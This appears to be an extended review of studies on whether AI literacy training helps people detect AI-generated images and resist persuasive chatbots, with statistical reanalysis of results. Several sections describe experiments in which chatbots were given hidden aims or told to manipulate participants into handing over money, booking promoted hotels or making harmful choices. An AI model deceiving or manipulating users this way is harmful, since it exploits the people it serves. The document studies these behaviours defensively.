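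The demonstration gave people correctly labelled real and synthetic faces to compare. Afterwards, 39 of the 72 people in that group mentioned at least one of the flaws the researchers had taught the others. They had evidently found those flaws by looking, and what they noticed may explain their improvement better than any understanding of the process.

Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing real faces during training protects people from becoming too suspicious. Among those who learned only about flaws, and so saw only synthetic faces, recognition of real faces fell from 59.1% to 54% between the second and third tests. In the demonstration group it barely moved, from 56.9% to 56%. But that group was already well below the 64% that participants as a whole had managed before training. Including real faces may have stopped further damage, but it doesn't seem to have prevented the initial loss.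 (Intelligence analysts also saw a few real images in the training that *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) evaluates.)

The skill also depended on how obvious the flaws were. All the synthetic faces in the lessons came from StyleGAN3 and had visible flaws. Across the three tests, people recognised 78.3% of StyleGAN3 faces but only 50.5% of StyleGAN2 faces, which came from an earlier study and had no obvious flaws. For the demonstration group, recognition of StyleGAN2 faces works out to about 36% before training and 51% afterwards, so the group improved but still missed about half.

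Newer images may have even fewer flaws for people to find. Geissler and colleagues presented their study in April 2026, but its test images date from 2024 or earlier. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on photographs and deliberately difficult Midjourney images. Average accuracy was 54%, and people who tried again improved little. Tips may also fail with good videos. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, found that a brief lesson on visual signs had no direct effect on how well 1,361 people in Switzerland recognised high-quality deepfakes in ten-second clips.

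### Understanding generation and making images

These experiments give little evidence that understanding how AI makes images protects people from being fooled by them. Geissler's explanation improved recognition of AI images by about 3 points in each study. A rough calculation combining the two studies gives a range of about zero to 7 points, so the explanation may help a little, but it is very unlikely to match the 13-point improvement from the tips with examples.

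The explanation didn't reliably change what people were willing to share either. In the main study, people without a lesson would have shared 14.7% of the AI images they had correctly recognised, while those who had read the explanation would have shared 8.8%. This reduction did not appear in the second study, and two weeks later the people who had read the explanation were more willing to share images they knew to be fake (11.7% against 2.7%).

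A paragraph or a demonstration is a weak substitute for making images, however. Someone who spends an afternoon asking for a couple holding hands in a restaurant will see merged fingers repeatedly, and may start checking hands without being told to. Chen's demonstration group picked up flaws in much the same way, from only 16 synthetic faces. If making images does help, the most likely reason is that people look closely at many of them, which they could also do with images someone else has made.

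Both studies also asked about earlier experience. Geissler's participants rated their experience with image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney, and those ratings did not predict how many AI images they recognised. The written tips were less helpful to those with more experience. The researchers suggest that these people may already have known which errors to look for, or may have been too sure of themselves to pay attention.

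The statistical model implies that, among people who read the tips, the more experienced ones did worse than the less experienced ones. If the more experienced people had already known the errors, we would expect the tips to bring the less experienced people up to their level, not above it. But this difference was the only significant result among 25 similar comparisons, and the researchers warn that several of their experience questions overlapped too much for the significance levels to be reliable.

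In Chen's study, about half the participants had used photo-editing tools, and they were no better at recognising synthetic faces than those who hadn't. People who had seen deepfakes before were more accurate than those who hadn't (64.8% compared with 58.1%). Neither comparison can show cause, because participants weren't assigned their experience. Editing a photograph is also different from generating one.

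## Intelligence analysts, and familiarity with AI as a predictor

Experience with image generators did not predict how many AI images Geissler's participants recognised, but it could still have affected how readily they trusted photographs. A small study of American intelligence analysts gives a rough idea of whether such experience affects trust. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested 32 analysts before and after a half-hour class in 2024 and asked them how often they used generative AI.

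### The class

The analysts judged 40 images before the class and 40 after it, from a pool of 50 AI images and 47 photographs. Each photograph had an AI counterpart showing similar people in a similar scene. The class covered the same five kinds of error as Geissler's tips, with 50 AI images as examples. It also included seven photographs with ordinary flaws, such as compression and poor focus, to teach the analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake. The analysts looked at slides and did not generate any images.

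Because some images are harder than others, the researchers divided them into two sets. One randomly chosen group judged set A before the class and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because of a 14.2-point gain on photographs, but both figures rest on the wrong comparison. They measure how much more one group improved than the other, and both groups had taken the class. The group that went from set B to set A improved by 10 points and the group that went from A to B by 1, so the 9-point difference mostly shows that set A was easier. A real gain on photographs would be remarkable, since most lessons of this kind help people catch fakes but make them doubt genuine images.

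To find the effect of the class, we need to compare scores on the same images before and after it. The regression estimates in the paper imply these accuracies:

| | Set A, before → after | Set B, before → after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% | 5.5 points |
| Photographs | 67% → 71% | 61% → 63% | 3 points |
| AI images | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% | 8 points |

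On this reading, accuracy rose by about 5.5 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 9), and most of the gain came from AI images. The paper's signal detection results, which average over both groups, are consistent with this. Sensitivity (d') rose by 0.36, and the criterion moved slightly, but not significantly, towards "AI-generated". If the analysts had improved by 14 points on photographs and only 4 on AI images, their criterion would have moved the other way.

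The class still did better than many others. The analysts became more skilled, and there is no sign that they got worse at judging photographs, although the interval for that change runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 10. Nobody took both tests without the class, so practice may have contributed a little to the improvement, and there was no later test to show whether it lasted.

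Kamali and colleagues suggest that 50 examples from several generators taught people more than the five in Geissler's lesson. The flawed photographs may also have helped, because they address what may have misled the Croatian students.

Some analysts also began to think like people who make images. In seven of the 115 comments they wrote after the class, they reasoned about how the image was made, and some tried to guess the prompt. They may have learned this from the slides, but about a third of the analysts already used generative AI often and could have had the habit before the class.

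### Analysts who already used AI

Before the class, analysts who rarely used generative AI were right 68.4% of the time, occasional users 73.0%, and frequent or daily users 72.4%. The intervals overlap widely (60.5% to 76.1% for rare users and 67.4% to 77.5% for frequent or daily users). False alarm rates differed much more, with rare users calling 40.5% of real photographs fake and daily users 18.5%.

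If frequent users made far fewer false alarms but were hardly more accurate, they must have missed more fakes. About half the images were AI-generated, so accuracy is roughly the average of the hit rate and the share of photographs recognised as real. That gives:

hit rate = 2 × accuracy − (1 − false-alarm rate)

Rare users: 2 × 0.684 − 0.595 = 0.773

Frequent users: 2 × 0.724 − 0.815 = 0.633

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
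|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare users | 77.3% | 40.5% | 0.99 | −0.25 |
| Frequent users | 63.3% | 18.5% | 1.24 | 0.28 |

Frequent users were somewhat more skilled than rare users, but the two groups differed more in their criterion. Rare users leaned towards answering "AI-generated" and frequent users towards "real". We would expect the opposite if using AI mainly taught people how easy it is to make a fake.

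The inference is fragile, though, because each group had only about ten people and the categories may not match. The accuracy figure covers frequent and daily users together, while the false-alarm figure is for daily users. Across all the analysts, the false-alarm rate before the class was about 36%. If the whole frequent third had a rate of 18.5%, occasional users would need a rate of about 49% to produce that average, yet the researchers describe false alarms as lower among people who used AI more. The 18.5% therefore probably comes from a few daily users. If the frequent group as a whole had a false-alarm rate of, say, 32%, its hit rate would be about 77%, the same as for rare users, and the difference in criterion would mostly disappear.

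Frequent users also gained the most from the class (7.2 points, compared with 6.0 for occasional users and 2.9 for rare ones). People who have used the tools may find it easier to understand what the errors look like. But these intervals overlap too, and in Geissler's main study the written tips were less helpful to people with more experience of image generators. Digital forensics experience showed the reverse pattern among the analysts. Those with none gained the most (9.2 points), and those with more than a year gained the least (2.0).

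Being an analyst didn't seem to help either. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger image collection the researchers drew from.

### Larger studies of familiarity

Several much larger studies relate people's familiarity with AI content to how well they detect it. Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, asked people to go through images, audio and video at the speed they would normally browse a news feed. Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, gave each person either images, voices or short news texts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested people only on portraits.

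| | People analysed | Measure of familiarity | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | 1,276 in North America | Three levels of knowledge of deepfakes and encounters with them | Various, all from before 2024 |
| Frank and colleagues | 2,609 in the US, Germany and China | Self-rated knowledge of deepfakes, on five points | StyleGAN2, Tacotron 2 and GPT-3, tested in 2022 |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 aged 20 to 69 | Frequency of exposure to AI, from never to daily | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, as of July 2025 |

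None of these measures covers whether people have made anything with AI. In the study by Cooke and colleagues, for instance, people counted as "highly familiar" if they said they understood what kinds of deepfake are possible and had come across many examples, both of which could come from reading the news.

Familiarity made almost no difference in that study. People who were unfamiliar with deepfakes were right 51.1% of the time, semi-familiar people 51.0%, and highly familiar people 51.9%. With more than 124,000 judgements, the study was large enough to detect a gap of even a few points. The published version of *As Good as a Coin Toss* suggests that the fakes had become too realistic for familiarity to help, or that what the public knows about deepfakes doesn't include how to spot them. Either way, nearly everyone performed close to chance, so there was little skill for familiarity to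 predict. The groups could have differed in how readily they suspected a fake despite their similar accuracy, but the results can't show this because they don't separate hits from false alarms for each level of familiarity.

Frank and colleagues did analyse genuine and AI-generated items separately. Their estimates show how the log-odds of a correct answer changed with familiarity, so a positive number means that more familiar people were more often right:

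| | Genuine items | AI-generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Images | −0.36 | 0.22 |
| Text | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| Voices | 0.85 | −0.68 |

People who knew more about deepfakes caught more fake images and text but also rejected more genuine ones. With voices, they accepted more of both. The trade-off in every medium is consistent with a change in criterion, meaning how readily they called an item fake. For images and text, they lost more accuracy on genuine items than they gained on fakes, so there is no sign of extra skill in those media.

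These people leaned towards "fake" when judging images, whereas the analysts who used AI most seemed to lean towards "real". The analysts' result may be noise, or knowing about deepfakes may have a different effect from using AI tools. Someone who uses a tool every day for harmless purposes may come to find it less alarming.

Frank and colleagues also asked about people's technical ability to create media, which is closer to hands-on experience. The only clear link was with recognising AI images, and it was tiny (0.07, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14). A smaller link with doing worse on genuine images was uncertain (−0.04). The questions were about media in general, and people answered them in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so few would have had AI tools in mind.

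Kim and Kim's results are more encouraging. Their participants averaged 85.2%, which left more room for individual differences to show. People with more exposure to AI were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.25 among phone users and 0.13 among computer users. Even the larger correlation means exposure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's accuracy rankings. Younger people also did better, and once the researchers adjusted for age, confidence and several other factors, the standardised effect of exposure fell to 0.07 among phone users and was no longer reliable among computer users.

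That adjustment may go too far. If exposure makes people better at spotting AI portraits and therefore more confident, adjusting for confidence removes part of the benefit. But the participants were volunteers who had found a quiz online, and people who enjoy looking closely at AI images may both seek them out and do well on such a quiz. The exposure measure also doesn't distinguish people who scroll past AI pictures every day from people who make them. Kim and Kim asked participants which AI tools they used but left the answers out of their analysis, so they may already have the data to compare people who use image generators with people who only see the output.

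### People who make pictures without AI

Professional artists provide better evidence that making images can help. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) reports that artists were right 75.3% of the time when telling human art from AI images, and did better than general users. They missed 25.4% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 23.5% of the human art, so they could tell the two apart (d' of about 1.4) with little bias towards either answer (criterion close to zero). They used their knowledge of making art to find inconsistencies in fine details.

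The artists had learned how people make pictures, which is a different experience from typing prompts. An artist knows how a brushstroke should end or how a strap should attach to a bag from having had to draw it, while a person using an image generator can get a finished picture without thinking about such details. Artists also spent longer on each image, and people with an unusually good eye are more likely to become artists. Even so, they recognized fewer than 70% of the AI images from Midjourney v6 and from DALL-E 3.

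The advantage may not extend to photographs. In the 104-person study that Ramos reviewed, neither media work nor editing experience had a significant effect on recognising photorealistic AI images. Ramos also lists a test with 161 people, including visual professionals, which concluded that people generally can't tell where an image came from.

### Newer generators

What people learn from one AI generator may not help them recognise images from the next. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people without forensic training the kind of pictures that turn up in consumer disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. People recognised 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus as fake, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They called 35.8% of the genuine photographs fake, so they did somewhat better than chance on the Gemini images, although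 the researchers describe the 48.5% as no better than chance. Still, they were much worse at telling Gemini images from real photographs (d' of about 0.3) than Qwen images (about 1.8).

A gap of more than 44 points between two generators is far larger than any difference these studies link to familiarity. People were also about as accurate on the last five of their 20 images as on the first five, so they didn't learn the differences as they went along.

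As a baseline for video, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found in *Synthetic Realities* that people classified 60% of clips correctly when half were genuine and the rest came from Veo 3, LTX Video or Wan VACE. Clips of natural environments were the hardest to classify, and people often mistook them for AI. Being able to spot flaws in AI faces would help little with these clips.

Pavão recruited mostly through personal and professional networks, and thinks the participants were probably more familiar with AI than most people. They still averaged only 54% on the test. The study had no comparison group of people less familiar with AI, but Pavão's choice of images suggests why familiarity might not have helped. Pavão ran each prompt through Midjourney several times and used only the most convincing results. People who make AI portraits may learn to spot fakes by the errors in their failed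 attempts, but someone trying to deceive others will discard their own failed attempts.

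## Playing the part of a language model before meeting a persuasive one

Spotting AI content is little help against a chatbot that openly tries to talk people into something. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested an exercise meant for that situation. The researchers randomly assigned American adults either to play the part of a language model in training or to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and the researchers analysed the decisions of 274 people.

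### The exercise

The exercise, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and follows the three stages in which developers usually train a chatbot. At each stage the player answers multiple-choice questions as if they were the model, and a running score shows how the training is going.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. The player sees an unfinished sentence and several possible next tokens, each with a probability, and picks the one that fits best. The score is the "loss", which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. It starts at 5 and drops with each good choice. Later questions use gender stereotypes and manipulative film dialogue to show that a model picks up whatever its training text contains.

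In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers. The player reads an example and chooses the response that copies it most closely. One example includes the fact that New York was once the American capital, so New York is the "correct" answer when the player is next asked for the capital. This shows how poor examples can make a model state falsehoods. In another question, the player produces a persuasive message about losing weight, again by choosing the option that matches the example.

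The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second program, the reward model, scores answers by how much people would like them, and the language model learns to give answers that score highly. The player sees which of two answers the reward model scores higher and selects it. In one question, the higher-scoring answer refuses a harmful request. In two others, the higher-scoring answers are persuasive, and one of them is tailored to the user's personal details.

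Short explanations throughout the exercise state the lesson, and an optional AI tutor answers questions. Four of the nine tasks deal with persuasion or manipulation. Players never write a prompt or generate anything, so LLMimic doesn't give them hands-on experience generating AI content in the strict sense. Like players of Bad News, they choose between prepared options, but they play the role of the system that will later try to persuade them.

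### Three chatbots

Fan and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another, adapted from an OpenAI test called MakeMePay, had instructions to manipulate people into handing over money as soon as possible, for no cause. In both cases participants imagined they had $100 and could give away any part of it. The third chatbot helped them choose a New York hotel on a budget of $200 a night, while steering them towards hotels it labelled "Featured".

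The chatbot succeeded if the person gave any money or booked a hotel it was promoting:

| Chatbot's aim | Success after the video | Success after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% (41 of 54) | 69.2% (36 of 52) |
| Money for no cause | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 26.2% (11 of 42) |
| Promoted hotel | 60.0% (27 of 45) | 44.7% (21 of 47) |
| All three | 59.4% (79 of 133) | 48.2% (68 of 141) |

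Participants knew that giving in would not lose them real money. The chatbots were also fairly old (the paper names GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4.1 in another), and people now talk to much more capable models.

### What "42% lower odds" means

Fan and colleagues report that LLMimic cut the odds of the chatbot succeeding by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). That sounds like a larger effect than it is, because odds are not probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

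odds = p / (1 − p)

After the video: 0.594 / 0.406 = 1.46

After LLMimic: 0.482 / 0.518 = 0.93

Dividing 0.93 by 1.46 gives an odds ratio of 0.64. The published ratio of 0.58 comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for which chatbot people met and for their background, including education, AI use and trust in AI. Lowering the video group's odds by 42% would take them from 1.46 to 0.85, and the chatbot would then succeed with about 46 people in every 100 (0.85 / 1.85) instead of 59.

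Even this estimate is fragile. If the exercise had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 4.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, which ranges from a very large benefit to almost none. By a rough calculation, if one more person had given in after LLMimic, the p-value would probably have been above the usual .05 threshold. The unadjusted comparison of 59.4% with 48.2% gives a p-value of about .06, and another of the paper's analyses gives p = .053 for the total effect.

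These figures don't contradict one another, because crossing the .05 threshold makes no important difference to the strength of the evidence. All of them are modest evidence that the exercise worked. The results for the three chatbots are in the same direction, although none is significant on its own. But if the true effect equals the estimate, an identical trial would reach significance only about half the time.

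As in the Bad Vaxx trials, dropouts add some uncertainty. Of the 469 people who began the study, 195 left early, failed attention checks or exceeded the limit on messages. Impatient people may have been more likely to quit the interactive exercise than the video, though the two groups looked similar on the background questions.

### Knowing more about AI did not explain the result

The LLMimic group rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 against 51.4 out of 70), but the researchers found no sign that this gain explained the group's greater resistance to persuasion. People who rated their literacy higher were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI didn't explain the effect either, since it fell by a similar amount in both groups.

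Answers to the individual questions suggest why literacy explained so little. LLMimic players were much more likely to say they could explain how developers train AI on data, but hardly more likely to say they could notice AI influencing their decisions or prevent it. If the exercise did make people more resistant, most of them don't seem to have been aware of the change.

Earlier experience with AI didn't predict who gave in either. Each step up a seven-point scale of AI use multiplied the odds of giving in by 0.95 (95% interval 0.73 to 1.22). Each step up in self-rated expertise, which ran from having only heard of AI to being an AI researcher, multiplied them by 0.85 (0.61 to 1.16). The second interval is wide enough that expertise could still offer a worthwhile benefit. The sample also contained very few people who never used AI, so it provides little evidence about the difference between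 users and non-users.

Experience in persuading others did predict the outcome, but people with more of it were *more* likely to give in. The odds rose by a factor of 1.22 (1.04 to 1.44) for each step on a seven-point scale of how often their work or study involved negotiation, marketing, sales or similar tasks. We would expect the opposite if such practice protected people. However, these people had chosen their occupations, and perhaps those who enjoy persuading others are also more open to a good pitch.

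The design can't show whether the benefit came from playing the model's part. The video was made in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and covered different material, so the groups differed in what they learned as well as in how they learned it. A third group that read LLMimic's explanations without playing would have helped separate the two. Some of those explanations told players that AI systems can persuade and manipulate, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a written warning can be enough to make people harder to persuade. Participants also met the chatbot in the same session as the exercise and weren't tested again later, so it's unknown whether any effect lasted.

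### Resisting a charity as well as a swindler

LLMimic seems to have made people harder to persuade in general. The charity chatbot's success rate fell by about 7 percentage points and the manipulative chatbot's by about 6. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of resistance applies to legitimate persuasion as well as manipulation.

The measures of skill and suspicion used for fake images make the pattern clearer. Suppose that refusing the manipulative chatbot counts as a hit and refusing the charity counts as a false alarm. (The analogy is loose, because people may have good reasons not to donate, and different people met each chatbot.)

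| | Refused the manipulator | Refused the charity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the video | 67.6% | 24.1% | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| After LLMimic | 73.8% | 30.8% | 1.14 | −0.07 |

Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two requests apart, was nearly the same in both groups. The LLMimic group was just somewhat more inclined to say no. But each percentage is based on only 34 to 54 people, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement in sensitivity.

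The amounts people gave look more encouraging. Donors to the charity gave an average of $72 in the LLMimic group and $63 in the video group, while those who paid the manipulator gave $43 and $61. Counting people who gave nothing as $0, the charity received about $50 per person after LLMimic and $47 after the video, while the manipulator received about $11 after LLMimic and $20 after the video. On this measure, only the manipulator received less after LLMimic. But just 11 people in each group paid the manipulator, and the money was imaginary, which may have made people more generous.

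Fan and colleagues also see a sign of discernment in the hotel task, which they class as ethical persuasion, because the LLMimic group rated that chatbot more truthful (6.2 against 5.3 out of 7). But this score measured whether people felt they had enough information to make an informed decision. The chatbot had instructions to encourage people to exceed their budget if the promoted hotel cost more, and it often stressed that rooms were scarce, so feeling well informed by it isn't obviously a good sign.

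General resistance would be a bigger problem where persuasion does people good. *Just the Facts* (2026), for example, studies conversations in which a chatbot reduces people's belief in conspiracy theories. An exercise that made people equally resistant to every chatbot would leave some of those beliefs uncorrected. A trial could check for this by having participants talk with one chatbot that argues for a falsehood and another that corrects one.

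### Whether people who already know AI resist better

Fan's result on earlier experience comes from one modest sample, but other experiments have looked at the same question. The most hopeful evidence comes from *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), in which 299 American Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure political topics with a chatbot and used its advice to divide up a city budget. The researchers secretly gave some of the chatbots a liberal bias and others a conservative one. People tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it was not their own. For example, Democrats who used a conservative chatbot raised the share of the budget for veterans by an average of 5.5 points and cut education by 5.7.

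Fisher and colleagues conclude that people who said they knew more about AI than the general population were slightly less affected. The clearest evidence came from Democrats discussing topics that conservatives usually support (coefficient −0.79, p = .01). Two results from the budget task were weaker (p = .08 and .09). With 12 combinations of party and outcome to test, chance alone would produce at least one result with p ≤ .01 more than 10% of the time if the tests were independent.

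A bigger problem is that the coefficient may not measure resistance to persuasion. The researchers scored opinion changes so that negative numbers meant a move in a liberal direction, and they describe adding AI knowledge to the model as a control variable. In such a model, −0.79 means that Democrats who knew more about AI moved in a more liberal direction than other Democrats, averaged over all the chatbots. That would be resistance if they were talking to the conservative chatbot, but the opposite if they were talking to the liberal one. To show that knowledge protects people, the analysis would have to test whether knowledge narrowed the gap in opinion change between people who used different chatbots. The main paper describes no such test, so the result is weaker support than the paper's conclusion suggests.

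Recognising the bias didn't seem to protect people from it either. Of those who used a biased chatbot, 54% realised that it was biased, but it didn't influence them significantly less than it influenced the rest. The sample may have been too small to show a difference.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found a link in the opposite direction. Its 407 British participants read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers, and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for the project's risks. They then talked with a chatbot that argued the experts had exaggerated. More than half of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds. People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI terms were more likely to end up agreeing with the chatbot, even though they trusted its competence slightly less.

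That doesn't mean they made a worse decision, because the scenario had no right answer. Their confidence in the experts also didn't fall significantly more than other people's. Frequent chatbot users trusted the chatbot more, but how often people used chatbots didn't directly predict either their decision or their loss of confidence.

| Study | Measure of AI familiarity | Link with the chatbot's influence |
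|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Frequency of AI use | Odds ratio 0.95 per step (not significant) |
| Fan and colleagues | Self-rated expertise | Odds ratio 0.85 per step (not significant) |
| Fisher and colleagues | Claiming above-average AI knowledge | −0.79 in one comparison (p = .01), direction of influence unclear |
| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity with AI terms | Decision: 0.18, towards the chatbot (p = .008) |
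| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity with AI terms | Lost confidence in experts: 0.08 (p = .22) |

The figures for Yazan and colleagues are standardised, so 0.18 is a small effect. All of these links are correlations based on self-reports. None of the measures covered whether people had specifically used AI to write something persuasive. These results give no good reason to think that ordinary familiarity with AI protects people from a persuasive chatbot.

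In the largest experiment, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They also asked participants about their AI literacy. The answers could provide more evidence, but the main text compares results by country, topic and instructions to the model, not by AI literacy. Because participants answered the literacy questions after talking to the chatbot, a bad experience with it could also have affected their answers.

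### Whether recognising tactics would help

Even if making manipulative content does teach people to recognise its tricks, the tricks may not be what makes chatbots influential.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 233 people, comparing a chatbot that had only a hidden aim with one that also had a set of psychological tactics. When people sought advice on emotional problems, the first led them to a harmful choice in 42.3% of cases and the second in 41.5%, compared with 12.8% for a neutral chatbot. In financial scenarios, the tactics seem to have made the chatbot's hidden aim easier to notice, since 28.9% of the people who talked to it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the chatbot without them. The two chatbots still led people to harmful financial choices about equally often.

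Akbulut and colleagues found something similar on questions of public policy. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but didn't make it significantly more effective. On finance and health, the instruction did make it more effective on some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt, which are among the easiest tactics to recognise, were associated with slightly less change in people's beliefs.

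In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people seek everyday advice from chatbots, most of which had hidden aims. They then scored the conversations with automated methods for detecting manipulation. The scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. The methods may be poor, but if obvious tactics caused most of the change, we would expect some correlation.

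Knowing a particular chatbot's tactics and incentives may be more useful than general knowledge of AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that labels a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. The labels reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. The 488 participants were experienced users who rated their AI literacy at 4.08 out of 5 on average, so even those who used the same chatbot without labels already had general knowledge of AI. Similarly, in Poonsiriwong's trip-planning experiment, a warning at the moment of manipulation worked better than a briefing beforehand.

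People would find it hard to label the chatbot's tactics themselves, however much they had practised. The interface took the labels from the chatbot's own plan, which users never see. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

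## A written warning before a persuasive conversation

A simpler alternative to any hands-on programme is to tell people that a chatbot may try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand wrote a 57-word warning for *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It takes less than half a minute to read, compared with about 15 minutes for the LLMimic exercise that Fan and colleagues tested. An afternoon of making AI content is hard to justify as protection against persuasion if it works no better than the warning.

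### Two experiments

People who got the warning read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also read that someone can "prompt" a model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may select information favouring one side. Everyone then talked with a chatbot for at least three exchanges and gave their opinion before and after. The chatbot argued against the person's initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle.

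In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome combined four opinion questions with a choice between two non-profits for a $100 donation. The warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second experiment, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 subjects, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 3.23 points, but the interval just includes zero.

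Another group in the second experiment was also told which side the chatbot would take. They shifted 3.50 points less than people with no warning, so naming the side had no detectable benefit beyond that of the warning alone. Both estimates are uncertain by more than three points either way, so a modest extra benefit is possible. But people may not have needed to be told, since they could soon tell which side the chatbot was arguing for.

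The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated drop was 0.83 points out of 100, and the interval excludes a drop of more than about 2.4. That is reassuring, but neither experiment included a chatbot that gave balanced information, so we can't tell whether warned people would have resisted such a chatbot too.

### A half or a quarter

Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). When they pooled the same data in points, the reduction was 2.06 on the 100-point scale (0.73 to 3.40), which is only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people without a warning moved on average.

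To get the percentage, the researchers divided the reduction by the shift in the matching control group for each combination of study, topic or style of argument, and type of warning, then averaged the 32 results. To get the other figure, they averaged the reductions in points without dividing first.

An invented example shows how a warning that always halves the shift can seem to remove much less. Suppose unwarned people move by 4 points in a large, precise study and by 12 in a less precise one, so the warning saves 2 points in the first and 6 in the second. An average of the reductions that gives the precise study nine tenths of the weight is

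0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points

The unweighted average of the control shifts is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30%, although the warning removed 50% of the shift in both studies.

By a rough calculation, the housing experiment supplies about nine tenths of the weight in the 2.06 average. The control average weights the experiments more evenly because their shifts differed so much, and its interval runs from 0.50 to 16.34. Dividing one average by the other is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the share of persuasion that the warning removed.

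The true percentage reduction could well be below 48%. The second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and condition, so some control groups will have moved a lot by chance. An unusually large control shift makes the warning's percentage reduction look both bigger and more precise, which gives it more weight in the average. This may help explain why the evidence looks so much stronger in percentages, where the estimate is 8.3 times its standard error, than in points, where it is 3.0 times. Some of the gain is legitimate, because topics on which people barely moved provide little information about a percentage reduction.

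However, people who start with a strong opinion tend to give a slightly more moderate answer when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Some of the control group's shift is probably this drift, which a warning can't prevent, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than the figures suggest.

The percentage is the better guide to what a warning might do against a more persuasive chatbot, if the warning's effect grows in proportion to the chatbot's persuasiveness. The figure in points measures how much opinion change the warning prevented in these conversations, which was not much.

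### Recognising intent

Psychologists explain such warnings through persuasion knowledge. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) developed this idea to describe how consumers deal with advertising and sales talk. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes it as people's knowledge of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers want. A shopper who thinks a sales assistant is just being helpful may take "this one is very popular" as information. Once she remembers that the assistant earns a commission, she may discount the remark or ask what else is available.

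*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) summarises older research in which telling people that a message was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. It also describes a more emotional reaction, in which people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold an opinion and resist to protect it.

Ma and colleagues attributed the benefits of their fake news game to persuasion knowledge, so a warning and a game may work in much the same way. A game can teach more than a warning, because players learn particular tactics as well as the fact that someone may be trying to influence them, but it is unclear whether this extra knowledge protects them further.

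### Knowing that it is AI

If recognising intent is what matters, knowing that AI wrote something should help much less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of label on 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96), so its effect was small at most. The label didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, and its effect didn't depend significantly on their earlier experience with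 AI tools.

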